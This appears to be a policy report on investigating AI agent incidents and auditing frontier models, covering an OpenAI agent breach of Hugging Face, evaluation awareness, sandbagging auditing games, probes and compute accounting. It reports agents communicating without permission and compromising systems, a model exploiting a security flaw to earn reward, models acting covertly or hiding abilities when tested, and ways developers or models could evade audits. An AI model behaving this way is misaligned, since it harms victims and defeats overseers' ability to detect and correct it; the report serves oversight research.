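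In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice after they raised doubts about the data, shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them publish findings that embarrassed it. OpenAI's own report quotes almost no model reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, complained, so the public would have learned much less without the investigators.

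The investigators appear to have reached their own conclusions, but their questions left out most of OpenAI's conduct. In August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the agents had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Both matters were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI had also missed warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

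OpenAI's decision to restart paused tests especially deserved outside scrutiny. On 4 July the agents' activity on the shared system caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some of its tests while it investigated. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating without permission again the next day. The investigators had no mandate to judge whether the fixes were adequate or whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests.

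### METR's proposal for finding root causes

METR had already described a more ambitious kind of investigation. It wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Companies would need to be selective because a full investigation of one incident could take weeks or months, and METR's May 2026 survey documented 44 at major developers.

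The table compares the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, with what happened after the Hugging Face breach.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and under what conditions? | Full transcripts, test environments and staff interviews | Largely answered for 7 to 13 July |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Running the same models in similar situations | Out of scope, and the main model was unavailable |
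| Did training produce the behaviour? | Searches of training data, and comparison models | Out of scope |
| Would the planned remedies address the cause? | The answers above, and tests of the remedies | Out of scope |

Investigators may suspect that a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, when its developer rewarded it for completing tasks. They could then use another model to search the training records for episodes in which an agent cheated and was still rewarded. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes one such episode. An agent that had to reproduce a program used a security flaw to look at the original, copied what it found and still received the reward.

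Finding many such episodes would not prove that they caused the attack, because a model might cheat for other reasons. In a stronger test, called ablation, investigators remove the suspect episodes, retrain the model and measure whether it cheats less. Retraining a frontier model can be extremely expensive, so they might have to repeat only the last stage of training, or use a smaller model, and then argue that the result applies to the original.

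An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed instructions from strangers on the message board. The terms did not allow the investigators to pursue this lead.

The right remedy depends on what caused the incident. If the only cause was a flaw in the test environment, fixing it may be enough. If training rewarded cheating, the next model may look for a different flaw. Better monitoring could help in either case, but it would have to catch agents that the developer had unintentionally trained to get around its rules.

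### The National Transportation Safety Board

Federal law lets the NTSB, which investigated the collision over the Potomac, enter an accident site and inspect a company's records without an airline's invitation. It can also subpoena documents and witnesses. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and recordings until the board takes custody of them or releases them.

The board still relies on the companies it investigates, because the people who built an aircraft understand it best. It can make the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers work alongside the board's staff, and the companies may propose findings. But the board chooses the parties, excludes people who represent claimants or insurers, decides when to release information and writes the conclusions itself. An investigator of AI incidents could use OpenAI's engineers in the same way without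 giving OpenAI a veto over the report.

The NTSB publishes its conclusions and much of the factual record behind them, but it protects some material. For example, it cannot release cockpit voice recordings to the public, although it publishes relevant parts of the transcripts. An AI investigator could apply a similar rule to chains of thought and publish the passages that support its findings.

The board determines the probable cause of an accident rather than who is legally liable. Nobody may use its accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can still sue using the underlying facts. The board can only recommend changes, and the FAA or a company may decline to make them.

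The comparison is limited because an airliner crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI developer may be the only one to know that an agent escaped. The Potomac report also took about a year, and a developer might replace the model involved in that time. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month of a major accident, and METR likewise suggests narrow early investigations to give the public basic information quickly.

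### Powers an AI investigator would need

The gaps in the Hugging Face investigation suggest what a law should let an investigator do:

1. Order a developer to preserve evidence as soon as it suspects a serious incident. This should cover logs, transcripts, test environments and the model's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at successive points in training). Running older checkpoints could show when the behaviour first appeared. The federal guidance of October 2026 asks for some of this, but it is voluntary.
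2. Copy records directly from the systems that hold them, including those of victims and cloud providers. The investigator could then check the developer's account against records that neither the developer nor its agents had been able to alter.
3. Run the models involved in a secure, isolated environment. OpenAI had good reason to lock its model away, but a law could require developers to keep such models available for supervised tests.
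4. Examine training data, rewards and earlier incidents, and require the developer to run reasonable comparison experiments.
5. Take sworn testimony from employees, including the managers who approved the tests. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and found them forthcoming, but an investigator can't count on that when somebody's job is at risk.
6. Set the questions and the dates in scope, and extend both when new evidence justifies it.
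7. Obtain enough computing power and suitable analytical tools. Goyal and colleagues argue that debates about how much of a model an auditor may see often neglect the data and computing that the work requires. The METR and Redwood team needed OpenAI to raise its usage limit tenfold, and safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol obstructed the analysis until OpenAI removed them.
8. Publish the findings without the developer's permission. The developer could request redactions to protect trade secrets, personal data or unrepaired vulnerabilities, but the investigator would decide, subject to appeal.
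9. Require a public, written response to each recommendation within a fixed time.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and legally require companies to publish agent traces showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could then check an investigator's conclusions as well as a company's. But the raw transcripts of a successful attack can contain stolen passwords and instructions for repeating the attack, so somebody would have to edit them first.

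Powers to compel evidence can make people less forthcoming. OpenAI's researchers answered questions and volunteered data during a live crisis, but they might have said less if they had lawyers present and expected a lawsuit. The bar on using NTSB reports in damages cases reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. An AI law could adopt the same bar and keep the investigator separate from any agency that imposes fines. It should still allow penalties for destroying evidence or lying to the investigator, because otherwise a developer that expected its records to look bad would have a reason to destroy them.

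## What access to a model's internals adds to an audit

Unlike an investigator, who works back from an incident to its cause, an auditor often starts with only the developer's claim that a model is safe, and has to look for problems that nobody has noticed. The problems she can find depend partly on how much of the model she can see.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Suppose an auditor with black-box access runs 1,000 independent tests and the model does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the model fails each test with probability p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 0.3%. But if customers use the model ten million times, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures.

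If no test fails, doubling the number of tests halves the upper bound on the model's failure rate. To lower that bound to one failure in a million uses, an auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. She could ask that many short questions and have software mark the answers, but she couldn't run that many tasks that each take an agent several hours.

The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 results are evidence of how it treats customers, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

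Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to a model's internals would help with two limitations of black-box testing. No finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, and black-box tests can show that a failure exists but not that there are none.

Access to a model's internals makes failures easier to find. An auditor looking for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can try one wording after another, but if she has the gradients, she can calculate which changes to the prompt bring the model closer to complying. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on openly available models and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

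Access to a model's internals can also help an auditor show that a failure is absent. Suppose she worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Asking it questions may turn up examples but can't rule the problem out. If she searched its activations and found no trace of the user's politics, she would have better evidence that its answers don't depend on them. It wouldn't be proof, because her search might have missed something.

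Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. An auditor can retrain a copy to stop refusing, and so learn what someone who stole the weights could get from the model.

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open which audits need more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues relied mainly on studies of individual techniques, but researchers have since run experiments that compare whole audits.

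### Forms of deeper access

A developer can grant each form of deeper access separately, and most of them without handing over a copy of the weights.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's stated reasons, and see whether it mentions a test | The model may not write down what influences it |
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to giving a different answer | They cover only the next word or word fragment |
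| Fine-tuning | Retrain a copy on a few examples and see whether hidden abilities appear | Retraining can also teach the model something new |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide | The public version may behave differently |
| Reading activations | Look for signs of deception or suspicion that the text doesn't contain | False alarms, and failures on unfamiliar cases |
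| Steering activations | Suppress the model's internal sense that it is in a test, then repeat the test | It may have little effect or unintended ones |

An auditor can read a model's activations with a probe, which is a small classifier. She might record the activations while the model plays an honest character and again while it plays a dishonest one, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe works on examples she held back, she can run it on the model's answers during an audit.

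To steer a model, an auditor subtracts its average activations on one set of inputs from its average activations on another. The resulting vector roughly represents the difference between the two sets. She can then add or remove that vector while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) notes that the published safety reports for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta describe models speculating in writing that they were being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had worked with OpenAI to measure how much difference evaluation awareness makes.

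Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model in situations where it could act covertly, such as by withholding or distorting information that mattered to its task. When they removed reasoning about a possible test from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who saw only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

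For this experiment, the researchers only needed to read and rewrite the model's raw chain of thought, which ordinary customers can't do. They didn't use its weights or activations. But the method works only if the model puts its suspicions into words. It also doesn't show whether the model still suspected a test after the researchers deleted the sentence saying so.

Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into text to check whether its Mythos Preview model suspected it was being tested without saying so. According to Apollo Research, it found unverbalised evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and verbalised awareness in 0.8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report, breaks the results down by turn of conversation and adds that 0.3% of turns showed both kinds, 9.4% were unclear and 83.0% showed no sign. An auditor who read only the text would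 have flagged 1.1% of turns, while one who also had the activations would have flagged 7.6%, or 17% including the unclear ones. The unclear turns make the measurement rough, but reading the text alone would have missed most of the awareness it detected. Anthropic later reported that its Mythos 5 model also showed significant awareness that it did not always verbalise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turns a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, into text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original. After training, the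 reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This tool helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in other languages. They needed the company's training data to confirm the lead they got from the activations.

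The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may include a particular king whom the text doesn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur across several neighbouring words, so they read the descriptions for themes and don't rely on single details.

A claim that a model suspects it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly, and found that their tool reported suspicion more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. One would expect these results if the tool worked, but they don't show how often it is wrong about a single answer. If an auditor accused a developer of hiding a deceptive model based on just one of the tool's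 descriptions, her evidence would be weak.

Evaluation awareness also doesn't always affect behaviour in the same way. When Anthropic suppressed representations of it in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased, according to Apollo Research. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such increase using a similar method on other models. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the measured bias nearly unchanged, while steering the model towards awareness cut the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression probably had little effect because there was little awareness to suppress. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's normal responses.

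Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always distorts black-box results. The Nemotron finding suggests that this assumption is too strong. An auditor should measure the effect in each model, which still requires more than black-box access.

Steering a model's activations is not always the best way to make it behave as if it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model that produces a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering worked less well. An auditor can do this with a system prompt, without access to the model's internals, but a more capable model may not believe what the auditor tells it.

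### Auditing games

Researchers can get around the missing ground truth by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Goyal and colleagues report that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model failed.

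This game is the clearest case of deeper access helping an audit, but only one team lost, and the winners had the training data as well as the model, so we can't tell from the game how much the internals contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents their activation-to-text tool to audit the same model. They found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, sometimes without the training data. Access to the internals can therefore be enough, at least for this one model and in tests run by the tool's own developers.

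The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made any of the models.

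For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, but couldn't retrain the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two real sandbaggers. One of the honest models was a copy of a small model the team already trusted, padded with extra layers that did nothing, and the team was 95% sure it was sandbagging. The game's scoring rules encouraged exaggerated confidence, but the team's suspicions were still mostly wrong.

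Black-box methods failed because the models that were underperforming on purpose had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked real. Changing the prompt sometimes raised the other models' scores just as much.

The probes did better, giving one sandbagger high deception scores across many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the scores. It had some reason for caution, because the probes also responded to double negatives, which the red team had trained two models to overuse.

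In the remaining 80 person-hours, the blue team could retrain the models. It repeatedly trained a model on one correct worked answer to a test question, then checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. This exposed the sandbagger that the team had earlier recommended for deployment. But the team ran out of time to try the method everywhere and classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Later analysis found that the method would have raised the other sandbagger's score on a hacking test by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to catch it.

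The same training raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The jump can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. The sandbagging model that would have gained 35 points on the hacking test had been hiding only 13 points' worth of ability.

Many audits don't need to establish whether a model hid an ability on purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack only needs to know its full ability. Training on a single example drew out full performance from both sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they rely on a test. But sandbagging planted by a red team may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own. The evidence also comes from one blue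 team and ten models, including five from a trial game, which is too little to estimate how often the method would work.

*AuditBench* covers more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

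With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool was black-box and raised the rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that used activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained more strongly not to confess. Steering the models towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, because it led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

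These results count against a general assumption that white-box tools produce better audits. They don't show that auditors can do without such tools, for several reasons:

- Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, where a persistent questioner will find them. The agent rarely had to look for an ability that a model was suppressing.
- The agent couldn't fine-tune the models, which was the most useful method in the British game.
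- The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to use what its tools turned up. In one case the activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on coding tests.
- Some of the black-box tools let the agent write the beginning of the model's reply or bypass the chat format, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do.

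Every target in the main experiment was a narrowly trained version of one model with 70 billion parameters. A problem introduced by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. Both activation tools and prompting might therefore do worse on a frontier model.

### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get more access to a model might ask for more queries or a larger probe instead. Goyal and colleagues tested this on three audit tasks by varying three resources together: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts she had, and how large a probe she could train.

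| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's response to a different input as the real one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
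| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

For each task, researchers trained probes at every combination of resources and drew lines connecting the combinations that worked equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from little access and plenty of data to more access and less data, an auditor can use more of one to make up for having less of the other.

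More access reduced the average error in estimating the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. A company that refused to reveal its model's internals would do little harm to an audit of this kind if it allowed plenty of queries.

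A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no predictions detected manipulated answers about as well as guessing, however many queries it had. It scored about 0.5, where the score is the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, and 1 is perfect. Access to the raw number behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the one between them added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

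When an audit runs through a company's own interface, the company might not be passing on the model's real answers. Asking more questions won't necessarily reveal this, so the auditor needs evidence that is harder to fake than an answer.

In the lie-detection task, most of the benefit of internal access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the score on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 when the auditor had no internal layers but only 0.06 when she had some. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

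The trade-off between access and transcripts also depended on the model. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where full access added 0.21. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A rule that set the amount of access based on one model could therefore give auditors too little access to another.

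The probes were trained on replies in which a system prompt told the model to deceive, and they did much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind in their training data but 0.67 on others. When models chose a false answer under pressure from the context, without being told to lie, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to 0.5. Training the probes on more transcripts generally made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because they became more specialised in the original kind.

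Auditors most want to detect deception that nobody instructed, but they can't be sure that the examples used to train a detector resemble it. A law or standard that accepted lie-detecting probes should therefore require results on kinds of deception that the probes had never seen. Even then, a low score wouldn't prove that a model is honest. Probes are more useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first.

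Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns from reading more layers of a model. They did not test fine-tuning, access to the weights or access to training data, so their results don't show that an auditor who can read one layer has all the access she needs. Two of their tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and they note that better methods might get more out of the same resources.

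### Apollo Research's proposed standard

In May 2026 Apollo Research, working with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed an access standard for tests related to loss of control. Outside evaluators would receive at least:

- the raw chain of thought;
- the ability to fine-tune the model;
- versions of the model with reduced safeguards;
- the relevant tools and the model's intermediate activations.

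Apollo Research recommends that if a developer uses steering to make its models less aware of tests, outsiders should get an equivalent tool. More generally, it recommends giving them the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. These recommendations to companies and governments are not binding. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, because it evaluates models for frontier developers and would receive the access it proposes.

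Under the European Code of Practice, adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators already includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and the raw scores behind the model's choice of words. Apollo Research wants guidelines that would set a similar standard for external evaluators.

Of the items on the list, fine-tuning has the best support, because a single example was enough to recover hidden abilities in the British game. The o3 experiment shows that it is useful to edit a raw chain of thought as well as read it, and the standard should explicitly include editing. Activations can reveal suspicions that the text omits, but the tools for reading them raise false alarms and miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. Support for steering is weaker still. In a simple experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to try to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit"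 to "mouse", and succeeded only about half the time.

Unlike a fixed list, a rule giving outsiders the same access as insiders would keep up as developers invented new methods. It would also be fairly easy to check, since a company's safety reports often describe how its staff tested a model. But outsiders would get only what the company had built for itself, so a developer could limit an audit by not building a steering tool. Apollo Research's minimum list reduces that problem for the forms of access it names, but not for methods not yet invented.

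## What an auditor needs besides the model

Besides access to the model, an auditor needs to know how the company secures, monitors and uses its models, and who decides what to do when a test goes badly. Without this information, she could get every kind of access on Apollo Research's list, find nothing wrong with the model, and still misjudge how safe the company is. The company may be running a more dangerous model that she never tested, and someone could steal the weights of even a well-behaved model.

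### A safe model in an unsafe company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should assess whole companies. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits. The proposal warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrongly treats it as representative of the whole. This can happen in four ways:

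- The auditor tests the best-known product while a riskier model runs elsewhere. A developer may also have research models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells.
- The auditor tests one configuration and customers use another. The weights can stay the same while the company loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends some requests to a different model.
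- The parts are safe separately but not together. A model that refuses to write a piece of malware may write its ten components for a program that requests them one at a time.
- The public interface is secure but the servers holding the weights are not. Thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

In the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased model ran most of the agents, and researchers had decided to switch off the classifiers. An audit of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed nothing about that model or that decision. Even full access to both models' internals wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the sandbox, because it was in other software.

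An auditor who tests only the model can also judge too harshly. A model that sometimes deceives its users may do little damage if the company restricts what it can access and monitors it closely.

### The records and the questions they answer

| Record | Question it answers | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training and computing records | What models has the company built, and how has it used its chips? | A powerful model that the company didn't declare |
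| All internal test results, including discarded ones | Did the company report typical results or only its best? | Several alarming runs before a reassuring one |
| Logs of incidents and near misses | How often do safeguards fail, and does the company notice? | Repeated escapes from the same sandbox |
| Security architecture | Who could copy or alter the weights, and would anybody detect it? | An unmonitored copy on a research server |
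| Minutes and other records of decisions | Who approved a release or a restart, and on what evidence? | A manager who overruled the safety team |
| History of changes to safeguards | Are the protections that the auditor tested still running? | A filter that engineers loosened after the test |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedures? | A check that everyone skips before a deadline |

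Discarded test results matter because a developer can repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing a safety test each time. If the developer runs the test five times, there is a 97% chance of at least one pass to show the auditor. She would interpret that pass very differently if she knew about the other four runs.

Decision records would help an auditor judge whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests after the July outage, which the outside investigators had no mandate to do. Minutes, if anyone took them, could show what managers knew about the cause and whether anyone objected. The auditor would still want to interview the people involved, since whoever wrote the minutes may have left out an awkward disagreement.

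### Structural, procedural, operational and technical information

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts audit information into four categories taken from work by Aidan Homewood and colleagues on outside compliance reviews.

| Category | Examples | Security risk if it leaks | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
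| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Low | Knowledge of who is responsible for what |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate | The ability to judge whether controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Medium to high | Evidence that controls work in practice |
| Technical | Weights, system logs, test results, code | Highest | Any direct assessment of the model, and much of the evidence about the systems around it |

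The category of evidence an auditor receives limits what it can conclude. METR reviewed OpenAI's plan for testing whether someone could retrain its openly available gpt-oss-120b model to a dangerous level. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from procedural documentation alone. It could therefore recommend improvements to the method but couldn't confirm the results by testing the model.

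Documents can also look good in a badly run company. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it hadn't patched known software vulnerabilities, and attackers used them. An auditor with only structural and procedural information might have approved of Equifax's arrangements. She would have needed operational or technical evidence to find the unpatched software.

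The boundaries between the categories are loose. For example, Gomez and colleagues list some logs as procedural and others as technical. A law that gave auditors access to "procedural information" would invite arguments over which logs that included, so the law should name the records auditors can see.

### Checking that nothing is missing

A company can mislead an auditor by leaving out some records, even if all the records it provides are genuine. To detect an undeclared model, the auditor can use compute accounting, which compares the computing power the company had with the uses it reports.

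Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips for 90 days, or nine million chip-days. It says it used 3.6 million to train a declared model, 3.2 million to serve customers and 1.1 million for experiments, and lost 0.6 million to maintenance. That leaves 500,000 chip-days unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time.

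If the declared figures are right, the company can't have secretly trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations in those 90 days. But it could have trained one above the EU's threshold of 10^25, or completed about a sixth of a run that would reach California's. The gap doesn't prove that any secret training took place, because the company may simply keep poor records. Poor records would also be worth discovering, since a developer that can't account for its chip use may not know what its agents were doing.

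The auditor also needs to check the declared figures, because a company could record a training run as customer service. She could pick jobs at random and look at what the chips ran. She could also compare the declared number of chips with purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity bills, which are harder for the company to alter.

An auditor could look for discarded tests in the company's computing logs, since every test run uses computing power and normally leaves an entry. If the log shows 40 runs of a biological-weapons test and the company has handed over 12 results, she can ask for the other 28.

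Compute accounting works best for large training runs. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes comparatively little computing power, and Brundage and colleagues note that someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They suggest comparing what the company tells auditors with what it tells the public, protecting employees who report omissions, and paying bounties for such reports. They also suggest that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

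### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits can differ widely in how much they check, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to rely on a finding. The audits they propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
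|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, raw chain of thought, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undeclared models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, computing and decision records, interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
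| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; all models and their internals, any decision, all relevant staff, extensive monitoring | The company has made no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

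Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the most advanced developers could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system less than three months behind the best available at the time.

METR's 2025 review of a report on Anthropic's Opus 4 model has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2025) used public evidence and further material from the company to assess Anthropic's claims, including the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

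At AAL-2, the auditor gathers most of the evidence herself. She also checks that the model she tested is the one customers are using, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. These steps would catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but she would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving her. That assumption may be reasonable for a voluntary audit, but it is less safe for a compulsory one, because some of the companies would rather have refused.

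### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They gave three reasons.

Nobody has a reliable way to show that an auditor has received everything relevant. Researchers are developing "proof of training" methods, which would let a company show how it produced a model and what computing power it used. These methods would make it harder to hide a large training run, but would not make it harder to hide a small change with serious consequences, such as turning off a safeguard.

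The auditor would also have to keep monitoring the company after checking its records, since it can change some safeguards almost instantly. One possible tool is a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction. It could send the auditor an agreed signal, such as whether a data centre was running an audited model or training a new one, without giving her a route into the company's network.

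The information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a company most needs to protect. Cryptography might let the company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but the methods still need too much computing power to be practical at scale. A trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute protected both sides' secrets during a test, but used only small models that weren't in production.

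Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. These dates are guesses about research that had barely started, so a legislature shouldn't write them into law. It could require AAL-2 audits now and fund trials of the methods needed for the higher levels. The case for AAL-4 is strongest between parties that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China if they agreed on limits and each wanted proof that the other was complying.

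### When a finding expires

An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and how customers get access. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed the change.

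Different findings would need checking at different intervals. An auditor might review the company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and look at training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the public interface. Gomez and colleagues report that major releases arrive roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a single model could be three releases out of date before the next audit.

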